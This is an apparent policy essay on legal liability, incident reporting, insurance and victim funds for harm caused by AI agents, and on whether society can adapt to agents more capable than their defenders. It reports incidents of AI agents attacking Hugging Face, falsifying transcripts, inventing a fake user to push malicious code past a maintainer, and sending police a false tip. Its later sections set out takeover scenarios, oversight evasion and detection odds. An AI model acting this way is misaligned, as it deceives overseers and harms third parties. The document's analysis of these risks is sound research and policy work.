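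SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents". These include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The bakery's lost orders are far too small to qualify. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody physically, but it might qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did falsify transcripts. A lawyer could argue that this doesn't count because it happened during a test, although the law exempts only tests designed to bring out such deception.

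The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to property. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, defines reporting "without undue delay" as within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

CIRCIA makes the victim responsible for reporting. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributed delays to the reporting rule partly to a shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security. September passed without a final rule, and Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November.

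In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The president's Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to Hoefer. It also put a defence official in charge of designing a process for reporting such incidents to federal officials.

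Data protection law comes closest to requiring anyone to tell victims. Under the EU's GDPR, an organisation that suffers a personal data breach must tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. This duty falls on whoever held the data. If an agent stole the bakery's customer list, the bakery would have to warn its customers, but the rule would not require the agent's operator to warn the bakery.

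Reporting deadlines also tend to start when the company discovers the incident. An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip in July, but the company didn't notice until late September. It told the police in early October, so a 15-day limit would have made little difference. A better law would require operators to keep records of what their agents do on other people's systems, search those records regularly, and tell any victim they can identify.

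### What the victim would have to prove

Once the owner knows whose agent it was, she can ask for compensation. Her chances depend on which legal rule applies.

| Rule | What she must prove | Does it matter that nobody instructed the act? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care, was careless, and so caused a loss the law recognises | Yes, if nobody could reasonably have foreseen an act of that kind |
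| Strict liability | The defendant's agent caused a loss that the rule covers | Usually not |
| Product liability | The product was defective and the defect caused the harm | Not in itself, since the unexpected behaviour may be the defect |
| Liability for an agent's acts | The agent was working for the defendant and did wrong in the course of that work | Perhaps, if the act had nothing to do with the job |

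In negligence law, an unforeseeable event can break the chain of causation between the carelessness and the harm. Since July 2026, a developer testing hacking agents can hardly call an attack on an outsider unforeseeable. A florist whose scheduling agent attacked an outsider would have a better argument. In California, AB 316, in effect since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that the harm was unforeseeable.

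Employers usually have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, sometimes even when they had forbidden the act. This rule is hard to apply to AI agents because it requires the employee to have committed a legal wrong, and the law imposes no duties on software. Courts can reach a similar result by treating what the software does as the company's own conduct. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal decided a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

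Strict liability has long applied to a few dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. A person who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was strong. It is unsettled whether running an AI agent could count as such an activity, and lawmakers would probably have to decide.

### Europe's new rules for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It settles an old dispute by defining software, including AI systems and software used over the internet, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

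A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer would therefore struggle to avoid liability by arguing that nobody told the agent to act as it did.

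However, only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. If an agent wiped a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of restoring them, but a bakery whose orders were wiped would have to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

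### One claim under two rules

Suppose an unidentified agent uses a leaked password to get into the bakery's ordering system and deletes a month of orders, costing the business £20,000. The owner's evidence is a network address that belongs to a hosting company. An English court can order a company innocently involved in wrongdoing to reveal who was responsible, so she could ask it to make the hosting company name its customer. American victims can sue an unnamed defendant and then demand the records. Suppose the English court order costs her £3,000 and works half the time, since the customer may have used a false name.

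If the damage is traced to an events firm whose agent was looking for caterers, she can sue the firm for negligence. She would have to show that a reasonable firm would have limited the agent's access or acted on a warning, and that this would have saved her orders. The firm could reply that it used a popular agent with the recommended settings. It might also argue that her loss is purely financial, because English courts are reluctant to treat a database as property. The courts also rarely make strangers pay for such losses. With expert witnesses, the case might cost her £10,000 and have an even chance of success.

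Under a strict liability law that covered lost data, she would only have to show that the firm's agent deleted the orders and what they were worth. The case might cost £3,000 and succeed nine times in ten. If each side pays its own costs, the claim is worth this much to her on average:

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Once she knows who the operator is | 0.5 × £20,000 − £10,000 = £0 | 0.9 × £20,000 − £3,000 = £15,000 |
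| If she has to find the operator first | 0.5 × £0 − £3,000 = −£3,000 | 0.5 × £15,000 − £3,000 = £4,500 |

She would do better to accept the loss under negligence but to sue under strict liability, where a notice from the operator would more than triple the value of her claim. A court might reduce her damages by a quarter because she had let her password leak, but the search would still be worth £2,250 to her. Neither rule would help her if the search failed.

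The evidence may also be gone by the time she looks for it. In the NIST workshop's programme, James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike describes AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged. A strict liability claim needs less evidence than a negligence claim, but she would still have to connect the deletion to the firm's agent.

### Can insurance fill the gap?

The events firm's liability policy would pay the bakery only if the owner could find the firm and successfully sue it. The bakery's own cyber policy could pay to restore its data and replace lost income, whoever was responsible. The bakery's insurer could then try to recover the money from the firm. The insurer is better placed to do this than the owner, particularly if the same agent has harmed hundreds of the insurer's customers.

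Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from liability policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. A firm that buys an agent could therefore find that its existing policy no longer covers what the agent does.

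In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. This suits a chatbot whose answers become less accurate, but it may not apply to an agent that does its task well and harms an outsider along the way, such as one that finds good caterers but also deletes one caterer's orders. Buyers would benefit from checking whether a policy covers harm to outsiders from actions the agent wasn't instructed to take. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits, which could let insurers charge careful operators less.

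Insurers have reason to be cautious because agents built on the same model may fail together. An insurer might cover 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a £50,000 claim. If the claims are independent, it can expect about 100 a year, at a total cost of £5 million, and premiums of £7 million will almost always be enough. If the only risk is instead a once-in-a-century fault in a model that all the firms use, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years and owes £500 million in the other. It could limit the number of customers using any one model, share the risk with other insurers or cap its total payments, although a cap would leave some victims unpaid.

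### Funds for victims with nobody to sue

In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. It raises the money through a levy on insurers, which motorists ultimately pay for. A similar fund could compensate victims of untraceable AI agents by charging the companies that sell or host agents. If untraceable agents caused 100 losses of £20,000 a year, an annual levy of £2 on each of a million business agents would cover them.

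The EU's new directive allows but doesn't require member states to do something like this. If a victim can't get compensation because no company is liable or the liable company is insolvent, a member state may use an existing compensation scheme or create one, preferably without public money. The bakery's professional data would again fall outside the directive.

A fund for unidentified agents would have more trouble verifying claims than the motor fund does. A victim of a hit-and-run accident can usually show that a car was involved, but the bakery may be unable to prove that the intruder was an AI agent rather than a person. Requiring proof would exclude many genuine victims, but without it the levy on AI companies would also pay for ordinary hacking and for firms that had deleted their own data by mistake. One answer is a broader fund for cybercrime victims, partly financed by AI companies.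 It could require basic precautions, such as backups, and pay only part of each loss so that firms still had a reason to protect their data.

The fund should also take over the victim's claim and pursue the operator if investigators later identify it. Otherwise, an operator could stay anonymous and leave the fund to pay.

### Would strict liability stifle useful agents?

The case for strict liability is strongest when the victim is a stranger. The owner harmed by the events firm's agent didn't choose it, can't inspect its instructions and gains nothing from it. The firm chose how much access to give the agent and keeps the profit. Strict liability also discourages activities that do more harm than good even when people carry them out carefully, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

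Suppose an agent earns its operator £30 a day but causes an average of £40 of damage a day to strangers, despite every reasonable precaution. Under a negligence rule, the operator owes nothing because it was careful, so it keeps the agent running even though the agent does more harm than good. Under strict liability, the operator would have to pay for the damage and would lose an average of £10 a day, so it switches the agent off.

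Opponents of strict liability fear that it would also make operators switch off useful agents. Suppose an agent earns its operator £30 a day, saves customers £20 that the operator can't charge for, and causes £40 of damage. The total benefit is £50, which exceeds the damage, but an operator who has to pay for the damage loses £10 a day and so stops using the agent. Small firms might also give up agents that a large company could afford to insure.

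The fear that lawsuits will drive companies out of a market has some basis in history. In the 1980s, several companies stopped making vaccines for the US market because of lawsuits over side effects. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault. The remaining manufacturers stayed in the market, and most victims no longer had to win a lawsuit. If an agent's benefits to the public justify its risks, the government could similarly subsidise its insurance. That would be fairer than leaving its victims to bear the cost.

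Lawmakers could also limit strict liability to agents that can spend money or change other people's systems without approval, and keep the negligence standard for the rest. The owner of an agent that only drafts emails for a person to send would then face no new liability, and firms would have a reason to limit their agents' permissions.

Strict liability would give operators more reason to hide incidents, because an operator that comes forward will almost certainly have to pay. If it owes the bakery £20,000 and there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone would trace the deletion, keeping quiet costs it £2,000 on average. A penalty for concealment would have to exceed £180,000, on top of the damages, to make telling the owner cheaper.

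## Does adaptation still work against agents more capable than their defenders?

Compensation is possible only if the victim, the courts and the insurers all still exist after the harm. That has been true of every harm an AI agent has caused so far, but an agent much more capable than its defenders might do damage that leaves nobody able to respond.

Bengio and colleagues expect that AI systems will eventually be able to get around any defences people design. A system with undesirable goals might win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and plant flaws in software it helps to write. If it did this skilfully enough, people could irreversibly lose control of it.

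Step by step, the argument against relying on adaptation is:

1. Societies adapt by learning from harms they survive.
2. An agent becomes much better than its defenders at planning, hacking and persuasion.
3. It pursues an aim that the defenders need to stop.
4. It gets past their defences, because it anticipated them or because it acts faster than institutions can respond.
5. Nobody can repair the damage, because the agent has disabled the means of repair or because the harm is permanent, as when people die.
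6. Earlier failures by weaker agents hadn't taught the defenders enough to prevent this.

The conclusion requires all six steps, although the agent can succeed at each of steps 4 and 5 in either of two ways. The agent doesn't have to hate people or be better at everything, and its aim could even come from a person who ordered the attack. Almost everyone agrees that societies learn from harms they survive. People disagree mostly about how much societies can learn from the early failures, and whether a very capable agent would also have the power to do lasting damage.

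### Is there a second try?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity won't get a second try at superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every field. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) compares the problem to running a space probe. NASA designed the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could fix faults from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another.

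The engineers had a remedy, but it depended on a part that could itself fail. An agent could break such a part on purpose, for example by deleting a company's backups before attacking its live systems. The comparison fits society as a whole less well, because society has many ways to correct a mistake. NASA could reach the lander only by radio, but a country has phones, paper records and millions of people who can unplug a machine by hand.

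Several researchers, three of whom are quoted in the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, have objected that the one-try argument undervalues practice. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI models on human feedback, expects people to learn a lot from trial and error. Sam Marks says AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve. Joe Carlsmith points out that people still learn from failures that don't end in catastrophe. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied this, but doubts whether people will learn enough.

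Whether adaptation still works therefore depends on rates. Suppose society faces seven serious incidents, one after another, each with some chance of being unrecoverable.

| Chance that an incident is beyond recovery | Chance of surviving all seven |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 93% |
| Starts at 20% and halves each time, because society learns quickly | 65% |
| Starts at 1% and doubles each time, because agents improve faster than defences | 18% |

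Fast learning helps a lot in the second case, but it can't reduce the danger of the first incident. The third case is more misleading because society has an 86% chance of surviving the first four incidents, and if it did, many people would conclude that adaptation was working.

Society survived the failures that led to the summer's break-ins, so its response is some evidence of how well it learns. OpenAI extended its monitoring afterwards, and three US agencies wrote guidance. But OpenAI's staff had let the agents carry on after a warning in June. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), looking back at the book's first year, add that the public learned only in August how much worse the events were than the first announcements had implied.

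Defenders also need time to practise against agents of roughly their own ability. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) doubt that they will get much. In the board game Go, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest within a year. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself and get the result of each immediately. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because every mistake on a real road can hurt someone. Taking over a country seems more like driving in this respect, although breaking into computers may be more like Go.

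The agent may not get a second try either. One reply to Yudkowsky is that both sides in a war have only one chance, and one of them often wins. If an agent's first attempt failed, people would presumably look much harder for the next one. This gives a patient agent a reason to wait until it is likely to succeed, and waiting would deprive the defenders of early failures to learn from. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not wait, but they were only trying to pass a test.

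### Does capability bring power?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a more capable AI system does not automatically get its way. They think the important question is how much power a system has to change the world around it, which depends on what people and institutions let it do. A hospital, for example, will want to see an AI system do well at less important decisions before letting it make important ones. The essay calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

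Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI adoption to take decades, because organisations change slowly. Factories needed about 40 years to get much benefit from electric power. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours. If important institutions adopt AI that slowly, they have time to find its faults and build in resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

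Slow adoption protects a hospital from its own AI system, but not from somebody else's agent. OpenAI's agents, for example, got into Hugging Face without anyone there granting them access. A trial of the hospital's own system may also miss problems, because the system may behave better if it recognises the trial.

The two researchers have since given more weight to rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think the pace of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it "must become central".

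Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers leading agents produced. If the gap lasts, it favours defenders, because nobody can grade an agent on thousands of attempts a day to overthrow a government. It would favour them much less in computer security, where an agent gets immediate feedback on whether it has broken in.

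Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that an AI trying to take over would also have to seize the military's weapons, build its own or persuade the military not to fight. As a company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He says agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they had controlled the entire internet and power grid. Armed forces also change slowly; the US nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

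Steckler accepts that an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but thinks it unlikely to overcome them all. How unlikely depends on whether the obstacles are independent. Suppose a takeover requires overcoming four obstacles, and the AI has a 50% chance of overcoming each. If they are independent, it overcomes all four about 6% of the time. Now suppose there is an even chance that the AI is very capable, in which case it has a 90% chance against each obstacle, or less capable, in which case it has a 10% chance. Its overall chance against each obstacle is still 50%, but it now overcomes all four about 33% of the time. People who fear superintelligence are generally thinking of something like the second case, since an AI able to deceive a general could probably deceive a factory manager too.

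### Christiano's warning

Although Christiano expects early failures to be instructive, he is now among the most worried of the well-known researchers. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Defence and remedy would both have failed by the time of a takeover, which he describes as a situation where AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and where anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

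Christiano gave shorter-term estimates in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers don't slow down. He had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

His reasons for this are mostly about how quickly people could respond. His main short-term worry, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), is that AI is automating its own development, so its capabilities could rise very fast. He also doubts that companies and governments would notice problems in time. If they did, holding back a dangerous system would be risky, because the companies' security is weak and someone might steal the system.

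Another reason is that training rewards AI systems for high scores, which isn't the same as doing what people want. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) gives an example from the UK AI Security Institute's July test, in which an agent invented a second user to help persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The agent treated a human check as an obstacle to get around. This is also the kind of early, clumsy deception that Marks hoped for, since the institute found it and the attempts against outsiders failed.

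Christiano's percentages are one expert's judgement, and they combine whether superintelligence will arrive soon with whether people could cope with it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 20 years away could share his view of the danger but still give a figure near zero for next year.

### What the defenders' advantages depend on

Defenders may together have enough advantages to stop an agent that is more capable than any one of them. *Always Account for Adaptation* makes a version of this argument. It recalls an expectation in early 2020 that an unprepared society would let COVID overwhelm its hospitals. Most hospitals coped because people changed their behaviour, though clumsily and with great hardship. Most people's computer security is poor because they have rarely needed better, so they could easily improve it if attacks became common. Defenders will also have AI, and rival AI systems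 would have reasons to expose each other's lies.

Defenders have an advantage in numbers because an agent has to avoid everyone who might notice it. Suppose its plan takes 100 actions and the defenders have a 3% chance of noticing each one. They will notice at least one about 95% of the time. If a more skilled agent cuts the chance to 0.1%, they will notice at least one only about 10% of the time. The advantage therefore shrinks as the agent improves. It also depends on whoever notices something telling the others.

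A larger group doesn't always beat a more skilled opponent. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. But the two sides in that game started with equal pieces. A grandmaster who gives up a queen at the start can lose to a good club player, and an escaped agent would similarly begin with far less money and equipment than its opponents.

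**Computing power.** Governments and companies own nearly all the advanced chips. If they could run a million copies of a good model against an escaped agent's thousand, they might win even if each of their copies were much less effective. This assumes the hostile agent isn't one of the million. An AI company's own models run on its largest collection of chips, so if those models turned against it, they would start with the advantage in computing power.

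Defenders have legal authority that agents lack. A court can freeze an account, and a minister can suspend a network. But these orders work only if somebody carries them out in time. If an agent could convincingly imitate a minister's voice and emails, officials would also need another way to confirm that orders are genuine, such as meeting in person.

**Trusted AI.** Defensive AI could respond at an attacker's speed. Bengio and colleagues point out that we first have to learn to make such AI safe and aligned, or defenders may be relying on a system with the same fault as the attacker. An older, weaker model could check a stronger one, because people have had longer to test the older model and it is less able to deceive them. This works only if the weaker model can recognise a harmful action. Hinton compares supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an adult. A five-year-old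 can forbid an adult to open a door and see whether it opens, but would struggle to check the adult's tax return.

All of these advantages are weaker if the defenders don't know what they are facing. *Always Account for Adaptation* concedes that adaptation could fail if AI capabilities are secret, concentrated in few hands and emerge very suddenly. Its author thinks this combination would be hard to sustain, because aggressive use of a new capability reveals it. But Hugging Face could not test its defences beforehand against the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the July attack.

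### One agent, many agents, or agents already in charge

Adaptation has the best chance against a single escaped agent. However capable the agent is, it needs computers and money that other people can withhold. Defenders mainly need to find it before it copies itself, because RAND found no reliable way to stop an AI that has already spread around the world.

Many coordinated agents are much more dangerous, particularly if they start inside an AI company. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises Christiano's scenario, in which a group of agents gains effective control of the company that made them and copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies then take over infrastructure that relies on the internet and overthrow the US government. The agents would have the advantage in numbers and computing power before outsiders knew there was a conflict.

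Coordination also gives defenders more to detect, because agents that work together have to communicate and one of them may refuse to take part. A few agents refused at Hugging Face, but a refusal helps only if the agent also alerts a person. The best time to act is while all the agents still run in one company's data centres, where somebody can cut the power. At that stage, society's ability to respond depends almost entirely on the company's staff and any outsiders who can see what is happening there.

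An AI system that already runs a vital institution doesn't need to break in, because it already has access and authority. Switching it off would also do harm. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. If they are right, slow adoption is a less reliable protection than Narayanan and Kapoor hoped. The gradual loss of human influence discussed earlier could leave institutions dependent on such systems without any attack.

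Defenders who can't outthink an AI system can still make it cheaper to act on their suspicions. Suppose a system runs a region's water supply, and its managers begin to suspect that it is preparing to do £100 million of damage. If switching it off would cost £10 million in lost supply, they should do so once they think the suspicion is more than 10% likely to be right. If they have trained staff to run the pumps by hand, so that switching it off costs only £1 million, the threshold falls to 1%. A very capable system might look innocent enough to keep the managers' suspicion below 10%, but keeping it below 1% would be harder.
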